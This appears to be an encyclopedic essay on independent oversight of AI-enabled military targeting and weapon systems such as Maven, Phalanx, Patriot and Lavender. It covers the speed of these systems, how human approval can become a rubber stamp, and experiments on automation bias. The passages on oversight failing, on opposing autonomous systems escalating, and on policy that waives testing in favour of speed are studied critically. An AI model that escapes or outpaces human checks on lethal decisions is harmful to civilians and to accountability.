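# Independent oversight of AI-enabled military systems that act faster than their overseers

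## The systems, their overseers and the difference in speed

In independent oversight of AI-enabled military systems, institutions outside an operation's chain of command examine the systems and how armed forces use them. These institutions include inspectors general, national audit offices, parliamentary committees and courts. The systems are weapons, or tools for planning, intelligence or targeting, whose output depends on machine learning or another form of AI. The software can display a new target in seconds, while the overseers work through document requests, interviews, hearings and written reports.

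Most of the published evidence is American and concerns the US Department of Defense, whose secondary name since September 2025 has been "Department of War". Israel and Ukraine use comparable systems in war. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) describes Israel's Habsora, which according to investigative reporting recommended bombing sites in Gaza at a volume no human analysts could match, and Ukraine's Delta, a command-and-control platform in which battlefield data now trains targeting models.

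### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The simplest example, a landmine, is a borderline case. It contains no AI, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that people sometimes classify it as an autonomous weapon. The international debate is mainly about weapons that would use machine learning to find vehicles or individual people in open, changing surroundings.

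A decision-support system recommends, ranks or describes targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The US Maven Smart System is the most publicly documented example.

Blanchard and Bruun split military targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing a list of targets and choosing the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon acts only in the third phase, while a decision-support system can shape all four, so its influence may begin months before anyone fires. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the attack can follow at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person acts on it. Anyone examining a decision-support system therefore has to examine the software and its users together. Blanchard and Bruun add that the two kinds of system can be hard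 to tell apart in practice, and that a person who relies too much on the machine may end up passively approving its output.

### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to spot objects in drone video, and its main developer is now Palantir, a US data-analytics company. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The software combines intelligence from many sources on one map. In 2024 it drew on 179 sources at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. A user can then select a detection and see which aircraft or other weapons could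 strike it, ranked by factors including time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches its effect on the same screen.

Before Maven, people moved information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer. Maven may greatly reduce the labour needed. CSIS quotes an assessment that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq War cell that had relied on more than 2,000.

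Accounts differ on the role of large language models. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven with Anthropic's Claude model to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), an analyst's article in Defense One, argues that Claude does not recommend targets directly and mostly helps the other components work together. No public evidence settles the question. The answer affects what an examiner would have to test, because an interface fails in different ways from software that picks targets.

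### The pace of the campaign against Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the attack had struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). CENTCOM, the command carrying out the strikes, reported about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and a total of more than 13,000 in the 6 April edition. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that CSIS put the rate after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day.

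The average was one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every four minutes over the first 38 days. Many staffs and crews worked in parallel, so these averages do not measure how long a person looked at a given target. The number of targets also differs from the number of strikes. An Israeli military official, in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), counted more than 6,000 Israeli strikes on 3,400 targets.

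Those figures all count targets struck. The evidence on how many targets the software proposed is much thinner. The Washington Post's unnamed sources said that Maven "suggested hundreds of targets" and ranked them by importance, according to a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Her figures describe the system's capacity, not what it did in Iran.

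How much of the pace is due to AI is less clear than some headlines suggest. Stanley said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) that the operation "leveraged" Maven to strike "13,000 targets in 38 days". CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not show how it arrived at that baseline. Caine, however, told the same briefing that the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, and mentioned hundreds of pre-planned targets. Manson told Tech Policy Press that 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

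The widely quoted first-day figure is therefore fairly weak evidence of what the software can do. The rate in later weeks would be a better guide, because planners had presumably used up much of the prepared list by then. The department has published no breakdown that separates prepared targets from new ones, and neither it nor Palantir would comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven performed.

### Who checks, and how long it takes

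The people closest to a strike are the operator's own personnel. "Operator" here means the person or command that uses a system, including whoever approves its recommendations. In the American sequence, as Defense One describes it, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and lists of places that forces must not hit. A specialist matches weapons to targets. A lawyer then advises the commander on the consequences of the various strikes, before planners and operations staff turn the result into orders. The lawyers are part of the operation and work on its timetable.

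The officials who decide whether forces may have a system are further away, and the bodies that review what happened are further away still.

| Overseer | What it examines | When | How long the work takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A particular target or recommendation | Before and during a strike | Minutes from detection to engagement in one US exercise |
| Internal lawyers | Whether a planned strike is lawful | Before the commander decides | Whatever the operation allows |
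| Weapons reviewers | Whether forces could use a new weapon lawfully | Before adoption | No standard period |
| Test offices | Whether a system performs as required in trials | Mostly before fielding | Depends on the programme's schedule |
| Inspectors general | A programme, an office or an incident | During or after use | Roughly a year for one evaluation of AI governance |
| National audit offices | How a department manages and spends | Usually after the fact, often at a legislature's request | About two years for each of two AI audits |
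| Legislatures | Policy, budgets and the conduct of departments | In the budget cycle and after incidents | A year for a budget; no limit for an inquiry |
| Courts | Whether a particular act or order was lawful | After someone brings a case | No standard period; appeals add to it |

The figure for the operator comes from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. He told a 2025 conference that one targeting cell using Maven had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). He added that Army leaders want units to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others, which would be one decision every 3.6 seconds for the unit as a whole. Nobody has shown publicly that a unit has met this goal with sound decisions.

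Among the slower overseers, the best documented is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. It examined the Defense Department's AI workforce from January 2022 to December 2023, according to DefenseScoop. In August 2024 the department replied to one of GAO's recommendations with a plan to finish part of the work by September 2026, more than four and a half years after the audit began. GAO recorded in September 2025 that it had heard nothing more.

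A second audit shows how much can change while an auditor is at work. In 2024 a Senate committee report asked the office to review the department's guidance on responsible AI, and GAO published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. In the meantime, Palantir brought Claude onto classified networks, the department told its contractors to remove it, and Anthropic challenged that order in court. The department also moved its AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering, issued a new AI strategy that puts speed first, and fought a war using Maven. Maven had over 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 in September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

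Comparing these two years directly with the 86 seconds would be unfair, because both audits dealt with how the department manages AI, which changes more slowly than a target list, and neither set out to judge a strike. Inspectors general can be somewhat quicker. In November 2024, the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) published *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s ...*, a review of how the AI office governs and buys AI. Its project number is from 2024, which suggests the work took about a year at most. A year of Epic Fury at its average rate would still have come to some 125,000 targets.

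### Three activities called oversight

People use "oversight" for at least three different jobs. The first is supervising an action, where someone looks at a proposed strike and allows or stops it. The second is approving a system for use, where lawyers and testers assess whether a given version is lawful and good enough to issue. The third is reviewing the record, where an outside body examines a series of past decisions to determine how often the system was wrong and whether its users did what they said they did.

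Supervising a strike, testing a system and reviewing strikes afterwards need different evidence. An officer supervising one strike sees that target at that moment, but not the error rate across thousands of strikes. A tester may know the error rate in trials but cannot test a database entry that goes out of date a year later. Officials have blamed that kind of fault for the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war. A reviewer can see both the error rate and the bad entry if someone kept the records, but only after the strike.

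Officials often answer a question about one job with an assurance about another. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said during the campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. That claim is about supervision and may well be true, but it doesn't address whether the recommendations those humans received were any good.

"Oversight" is also used more loosely to mean administrative management, as when CSIS writes that "oversight" of Maven has moved from one Pentagon office to another. According to GAO, the AI office that now manages Maven has "primary policy oversight responsibility" for AI in the Defense Department and is also responsible for leading the department's adoption of AI. An oversight body in the stricter sense stands outside the chain of command for an operation and examines the system or its use. It is at least doubtful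 whether an office that promotes a technology can also do that.

This raises three questions. The first is whether a slower body can assess a faster system at all and, if so, for which of the three jobs. Until such a body reports, the public has mostly self-certification to rely on, which is a statement by those who build, buy or use a system that it is sound. A sound system works as claimed, within stated error limits and the law, in the conditions of actual use. Stanley's assurance in the Breaking Defense report that his office diligently tests its algorithms is an example of self-certification. The second question is how much such an assurance is worth when the person giving it is also responsible for the system's success. The third is what an independent audit would require in practice, if auditors are to work to stated criteria from evidence they obtain themselves, and the audited party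 is not to choose, pay or direct them.

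## What it means for a system to act faster than its overseer

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described this problem decades before armed forces used machine learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but worried that they would understand it too late.

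He argued that machines work much faster than people over a limited range of tasks. A person may therefore work out how a machine performed a task only after it has finished, when even accurate criticism cannot change the result. In the same way, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work.

Wiener also distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing when to stop it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. The sorcerer's apprentice could drown while searching his master's books for a spell to stop the broom, even if one exists. A stop button on a weapon is of little use if the operator cannot tell in time whether to press it. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure beforehand that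 its purpose is the one they really want.

He relied mostly on analogies, but also cited draughts programs that learned to beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has since applied his argument to weapons. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she argues that the faster and more complex the software is, the more it directs what operators pay attention to and do, even when a person still approves each attack.

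### Three senses of tempo

"Tempo" can mean three things, and a system may be fast in one sense and slow in another.

**Reaction time** is the interval between a system detecting something and its action taking effect. If that interval is shorter than a person needs to understand the situation, nobody can usefully supervise the action.

**Volume** is the number of decisions or recommendations a system produces in a given time. High volume makes it impossible to examine every decision, even from the records months later, because new cases arrive faster than a reviewer can close old ones.

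**Rate of software change** is how often the developer alters the system's models, data or settings. Frequent changes make approval before use ineffective, because forces no longer have the version that testers examined. If a developer issued a new model every three months, for example, a year-long evaluation of the first version would end as the fourth replacement arrived. Performance can also decline without any update, a problem that Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call drift in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*.

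The right remedy depends on why oversight falls behind. Hiring more reviewers helps when there are too many decisions to review, but not when an incoming missile leaves too little time to review one. A longer pause before firing doesn't help a tester whose report covers a model that the developer has withdrawn.

### Does speed make oversight impossible?

The pessimistic argument has three steps:

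1. The system decides in less time than an overseer needs to assess one decision.
2. Oversight requires assessing each decision before it takes effect.
3. Oversight of such a system is therefore impossible.

AI-enabled military systems often produce outputs faster than their overseers can review them, but this speed matters less than the time until a decision takes effect. For example, a decision-support system may recommend a target in a second for a strike the next day, which can leave people time to review the recommendation.

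Not all oversight requires assessing every decision in advance. Commanders oversee soldiers and pilots without approving every shot. They train them, set rules for opening fire and investigate when something goes wrong. Of the three jobs called oversight, only supervising an action requires someone to review each decision beforehand. Wiener himself noted that a chess player does two kinds of work, playing the game at hand and studying the record of many games to learn which policies win. He had players and learning machines in mind, but an auditor can study a targeting system's record in the same way and take as long as necessary.

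One good reason not to dismiss the claim altogether is that a review cannot bring back people killed in a strike.

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, and under customary law, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) asks when an operator has met this duty if the weapon itself will find the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the operator must meet it in full before launch. Sari argues instead that the duty continues until the system has identified the target, because the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, and at launch nobody yet knows which one that will be. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target legally and singling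 out the particular target, and he examines how people and machines might share these tasks.

If Sari is right, every target must be verified before the attack, but that duty falls on the attackers. An inspector general only has to find out whether the operator and the machine together verify targets reliably. The pessimistic argument therefore rules out an outside veto over each fast decision, but not prior approval or later review. How well approval and review work depends on the system.

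### Missile defence: seconds to react

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft that have got past their other defences. According to the US Navy's fact file *MK 15*, the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It ranks threats at about 9,100 metres and engages them at 3,600, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, would cover the distance between those points in about 18 seconds and reach the ship 12 seconds later. At twice the speed of sound, those times would be about 8 and 5 seconds.

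No outside body could assess an engagement in that time, and the crew can do little more than let it run or stop it. People therefore make most of the important choices earlier. The Navy uses simulation to plan and evaluate live-fire tests of the Phalanx gun, according to NAVSEA, its ship-systems command. When a ship links Phalanx to its other weapons, the ship's command system controls the gun's operating mode and preset rules, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Aegis, the US Navy system that connects a ship's radar to its missiles, also goes from detection to engagement in seconds, but supervisors can override its pairing of weapons with targets.

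Phalanx shows that a reaction time of seconds does not rule out oversight, but it is an easy case. It has been in service since 1980, engagements are rare, and navies have so far used such weapons mainly against missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, points out that older systems such as Aegis and the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, whereas a machine-learning model can fail without warning outside the conditions of its training. The published material on testing also comes from the Navy itself, so it is not evidence that anyone independent has checked the tests that take place.

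Supervision can fail even under such favourable conditions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army then put launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In a later incident, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the change triggered an automatic engagement. He either did not know that it would or had forgotten. The human step failed as a safeguard because the person taking it was unaware of its effect, which is close to what Wiener feared. Investigators could at least establish afterwards what had happened, because the system followed traceable rules.

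### Target recommendations: too many to check

With a target-recommendation system, volume is usually a bigger problem than reaction time, because a person must approve each strike. Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day and a careful review of each takes 30 minutes, enough to look at the source imagery, check how old it is and search the list of protected sites. Reviewing them all would take 500 person-hours a day, or about 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts.

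The table varies both assumptions. The lowest volume is the average number of targets US forces struck per day in the first 38 days against Iran, and the highest is Manson's figure for Maven's capacity. The table therefore gives only a sense of scale.

| Cases per day | Reviewers at 5 minutes each | Reviewers at 30 minutes each | Reviewers at 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | 4 | 22 | 86 |
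| 1,000 | 11 | 63 | 250 |
| 5,000 | 53 | 313 | 1,250 |

A large armed force could provide most of these staffs; one used more than 2,000 people in a single targeting cell in Iraq. But fully reviewing a large volume of recommendations uses up some of the labour that the software was meant to save. If the 20-person cell in the US Army exercises did nothing but review 1,000 recommendations a day, each recommendation would get less than ten minutes.

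Problems start when a command accepts this volume of cases without enough reviewers. Forty reviewers could clear 640 of the 1,000 daily cases, so the backlog would grow by 360 a day. The command would then have to hold back strikes, skip some reviews or shorten all of them. Outsiders would be least likely to notice shortened reviews, because every recommendation would still get an approval. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said that AI in Ukraine had shortened decisions from hours to minutes, and that the person deciding often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

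Extra reviewers also add little if they see only what the software shows them. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national-security publication, argues that a reviewer of an AI target list can spot entries that look obviously wrong but cannot confirm that the reasoning was right, because the reviewer cannot go through all the intelligence behind the list. The 30-minute figure depends on reviewers being able to open the underlying evidence. Without that access, a longer review mostly gives them more time to look at the same screen, which people have a well-known tendency to trust.

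An outside body has an easier task than the operator because it can examine a sample of past recommendations instead of all of them. It still needs to know how many recommendations there were, what the reviewers saw and how long they spent on each one.

### Opposing systems that react to each other

Phalanx and Maven each have one operator who can, at least in principle, switch the system off. When two hostile systems face each other, no one controls both. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a system patrolling a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. If there were another autonomous system on the other side, it would detect real fire, correctly classify it as an attack and fire back. Both systems might be working as their developers intended, apart from the first system's initial mistake.

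If two opposing systems each took two seconds to detect and respond to the other's actions, they would make 30 responses between them in a minute. If an officer needed five minutes to reach a commander, the systems would have responded about 150 times before the officer could ask what to do. Real exchanges of fire would usually be slower, because missiles and drones take time to arrive and ammunition runs out. Electronic jamming and attacks on computer networks could come closer to that pace.

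Oversight of every kind is difficult when opposing AI systems respond to each other. Supervisors may be too late to intervene. Testers on one side cannot try their system against the other side's real software, and even if they had a good copy, the enemy's next update could make their results worthless. Reviewers would have only their own side's records, which might show a response but not what the other system had detected.

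There is little evidence that such escalation will happen. The border example is hypothetical and involves only one machine, and the rest of the argument is reasoning about how two machines might interact. The possibility is still a reason for caution, since a state could hardly test it by experiment.

Keith Dear, who runs a technology centre at Fujitsu, has compared future war to stock trading, which people largely leave to computers because it is too fast for them. In Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, he expects AI to monitor AI, with people doing the setup beforehand. The comparison leaves out an important safeguard, which is that an exchange can suspend trading for everyone when prices fall too fast. Nobody can suspend a battle for both sides, so states would have to build limits into their own systems in advance or agree on them with their adversaries.

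### How far speed is a choice

How long Phalanx has to respond depends on the attacker and the laws of physics. Much of the other speed in this field comes from choices that commanders, ministers and buyers could make differently, such as how many recommendations a staff must handle in a day and how soon a new model goes into service.

The US government has chosen to go faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the department's AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026). He tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment normally means how closely an AI system does what people intend. His orders bear on all three senses of tempo:

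- The department's AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
- A project called Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- The AI office must report each month on how fast the main projects deploy and how quickly they complete an operational cycle.
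- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

The memorandum also calls for measures of use and of effect on missions, but its public text contains no measure of how often recommendations are wrong or how long people have to review them. A manager who reports on speed every month and never on errors has an incentive to favor speed over accuracy, whatever the manager's intentions. How often a model changes depends on the suppliers, but the 30-day rule leaves little time for an outside examination before each change.

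Congress could protect some time for review by law, because the board cannot waive statutes. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026. The bill would require the department to keep records of how it selected targets and to review a system again after significant changes to its AI.

A more unusual proposal would slow the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule for operational need. The group's longer paper adds that commanders who waive it would have to notify Congress.

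The five-second figure comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal picture of the traffic, and beyond about seven, extra time helped less. Studies of combat identification suggested an upper limit, because positional information ten seconds late made soldiers noticeably worse at telling friend from foe. The group calls five seconds a minimum and says that operators also need training and well-designed displays.

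That caution is justified because seeing where the other cars are is much simpler than working out whether a building is still a barracks, and the Patriot operator may have had more than five seconds. The rule would also do very little to limit the volume of decisions. At five seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 recommendations in under an hour and a half, and two people could meet the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. The minimum may give people time to react before a weapon fires, but not enough time to assess the target.

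The main objection to any such limit is that an adversary without one would gain an advantage. Dear calls keeping a person in the loop at such speeds "a choice to lose". Rupert Jones, a retired British major general, said at the same event that a side making faster decisions will probably gain momentum even if those decisions are imperfect. The Cipher Brief article makes the argument at greatest length, but its figures come from cyber security, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it has fallen from about a year to less than a day since 2021. For lethal weapons, it mostly asserts that adversaries are moving faster, and it concedes that lethal decisions raise harder questions.

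The reply is strong when both sides must act within the same few seconds, as with an incoming missile, and the five-second proposal already exempts that case. It is also somewhat persuasive for a mobile launcher that will drive off within minutes. It is weak for a building that has been on planners' lists for months, like many of the targets on the first day against Iran. Another half-hour of checking those targets would seldom have changed the military result. The Cipher Brief article itself accepts that commanders should sometimes slow a system or narrow its scope to make review possible, and that otherwise they should treat its decisions as autonomous and design controls accordingly.

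Keeping records and examining them later does not slow a system down in battle, so fear of a faster enemy is not a reason to avoid either. Slowing software changes is harder to judge, because some changes correct dangerous faults. Maven's developers first trained its image recognition on scenes from the Middle East, and it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until they added satellite images of that country. A rule that froze the software during a year-long evaluation would have left this fault uncorrected for the whole year.

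## Operator approval and independent assessment

When an officer approves a recommended target, the system logs the officer's name and the time. The entry is the same whether the officer studied the evidence for half an hour or clicked at once, so it does not show whether the officer assessed the target, that is, checked whether the recommendation was right. Approval only authorises the recommendation. A commander may approve a target that nobody has assessed, and an analyst may assess one without having the authority to approve it.

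Independent assessment requires time, information that the system did not supply, the skill to judge that information, and real freedom to refuse. Each is worth little without the others. For example, a reviewer who spots a mistake but cannot refuse has no way to stop it.

Anna Mysyshyn told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, held in the US House of Representatives on 16 September 2026, that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. Her testimony drew on Ukraine's experience and did not measure how often approval fails, but research on oversight supports her reasoning. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue that people can intervene usefully only if they understand that action is needed and have the power to take it. They warn that badly designed oversight leaves people responsible for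 preventing harm that they cannot prevent.

According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), a US House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This is stricter than the bill's general rule for lethal uses, which asks for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" and so might accept approval without an independent check. But a non-AI source can also be wrong. A database entry typed by a person would presumably count, even if it were as out of date as the entry blamed for the Minab school strike. The second source also has to be recent and must not rely on the same data as the first.

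### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because a machine gave it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a preprint of a 2024 journal article, reports a large early test with a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to have made people more trusting than none. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure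 reliance on the AI rather than error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared them with 702 respondents to the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft from its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough detail to check the advice. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the survey respondents switched to its answer in 18.2% of cases and the cadets in 8.3%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

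Both percentages probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they appear to include people whose first answer was wrong and who therefore had no correct answer to abandon. In untimed practice rounds, the public got 52% right and the cadets 77%. If each group did as well in the timed rounds, wrong advice overturned roughly a third of the public's correct answers and a tenth of the cadets'.

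This result is encouraging for armed forces, but its cause is unclear. The public's practice score was barely better than guessing between two options, so many of them had little ability to judge for themselves, but the gap between them and the cadets remained after adjusting for those scores. Military training may explain the gap, and so may familiarity with AI, which was greater among the cadets in 2025 than among the public in 2022. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they overlook a danger that the machine does not flag.

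One of its findings is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The advice was equally reliable under both descriptions, because the researchers had randomised the errors. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as sensible calibration, since a well-tested system deserves more trust, but the cadets were trusting an assurance they could not check. An operator who hears that a developer has thoroughly tested a targeting system is in much the same position, which is a problem for anyone relying on operators as a check.

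More time does not help much if there is nothing further to look at. In the first experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw eight images in succession for 0.65 seconds each. Each image carried a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had unlimited time to decide which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random.

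When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. In 61.9% of those cases, their decision whether to fire a simulated missile went against their first identification. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They had time and formal freedom to refuse, but they could not look at the evidence again. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to copy real targeting, and it differs too much from the aircraft task for a direct comparison. Still, the result is a reason for concern about reviewers who see only what the software shows them.

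Direct evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make its effects more severe.

Skill seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found evidence of the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks suited to their work, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Figures from the general public may therefore overstate the bias among trained analysts. But they don't show how carefully those analysts would read the two-hundredth recommendation of a shift.

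None of the aircraft or robot experiments reproduced the pressures that can keep a subordinate from refusing. Participants had no superior waiting for an answer, no daily target and no career at stake. Evidence about those pressures has to come from actual operations.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the identification system meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made an error and crews worked in an organisation that normally left the system on its automatic settings.

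Army investigators also blamed the crews' trust in the machine. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), they found automation bias throughout the Patriot community, which had a culture of "trusting the system without question". In both cases, people were in the loop and had the final authority to fire.

That authority was mainly formal. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to engage, though some accounts give ten seconds or less. Even a more sceptical crew would have needed a source other than the Patriot's own display to discover the mistake in that time. In the later incident, the officer who readied the launchers did not mean to fire. Automation bias alone is therefore not enough to explain the two incidents.

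Operators can also cause deaths by wrongly rejecting a system's output. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting the Aegis system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner. Operators need a way to tell which recommendations to refuse, and training them to refuse more often would not be an improvement in itself.

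### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the software had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90% of the time. They said that early in the war, officers often spent about twenty seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. One said he contributed nothing except a stamp of approval.

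The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition and complies with the military's own restrictions.

Kahn and colleagues partly side with the military. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they write that the accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept.

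The accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the officers described what they did and the military described what its rules require. If commanders had accepted a 90% accuracy rate and asked only for a quick check, an officer who took twenty seconds was following the procedure, and the fault would lie with whoever set that procedure. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when standing procedures direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the excess trust is caused by a decision higher up, not by an individual's bias.

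If the officers' figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, though not everyone on the list became the target of a strike. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of the mistakes, because a man the software had mistaken for a militant would pass. An extra ten minutes would have helped only if officers had used it to examine the reasons for suspecting him.

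Neither side has published logs of review times, so the only available evidence is anonymous testimony for the twenty-second figure and a denial from the institution under suspicion.

### The argument for control by design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that armed forces expect too much of the last human check. Any method of finding targets will miss some real threats and wrongly identify some harmless people as threats. How much of each error to accept depends on doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability, so commanders should decide it in advance. An operator in combat is under stress and has the same information as the system but less capacity to process it. Santoro concludes that control lies mainly in design, and that a last-minute human check cannot reliably make up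 for a poor system.

Santoro's example is a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers who then see a white van must judge from its movements and timing whether it is the right one. He argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, developers can build them into a model. If the situation is too unusual for the model, a tired soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. He would still keep people at the front, but to watch for signs that the whole system is drifting or failing rather than to second-guess each decision.

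The argument fits missile defence well but is less convincing for planned strikes, because it assumes the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". A soldier who can radio a patrol near the van has more information, as does an analyst who finds last week's photograph of a building. Even a well-designed model can make a bad recommendation from an outdated database entry, and a person with a newer image may notice the error.

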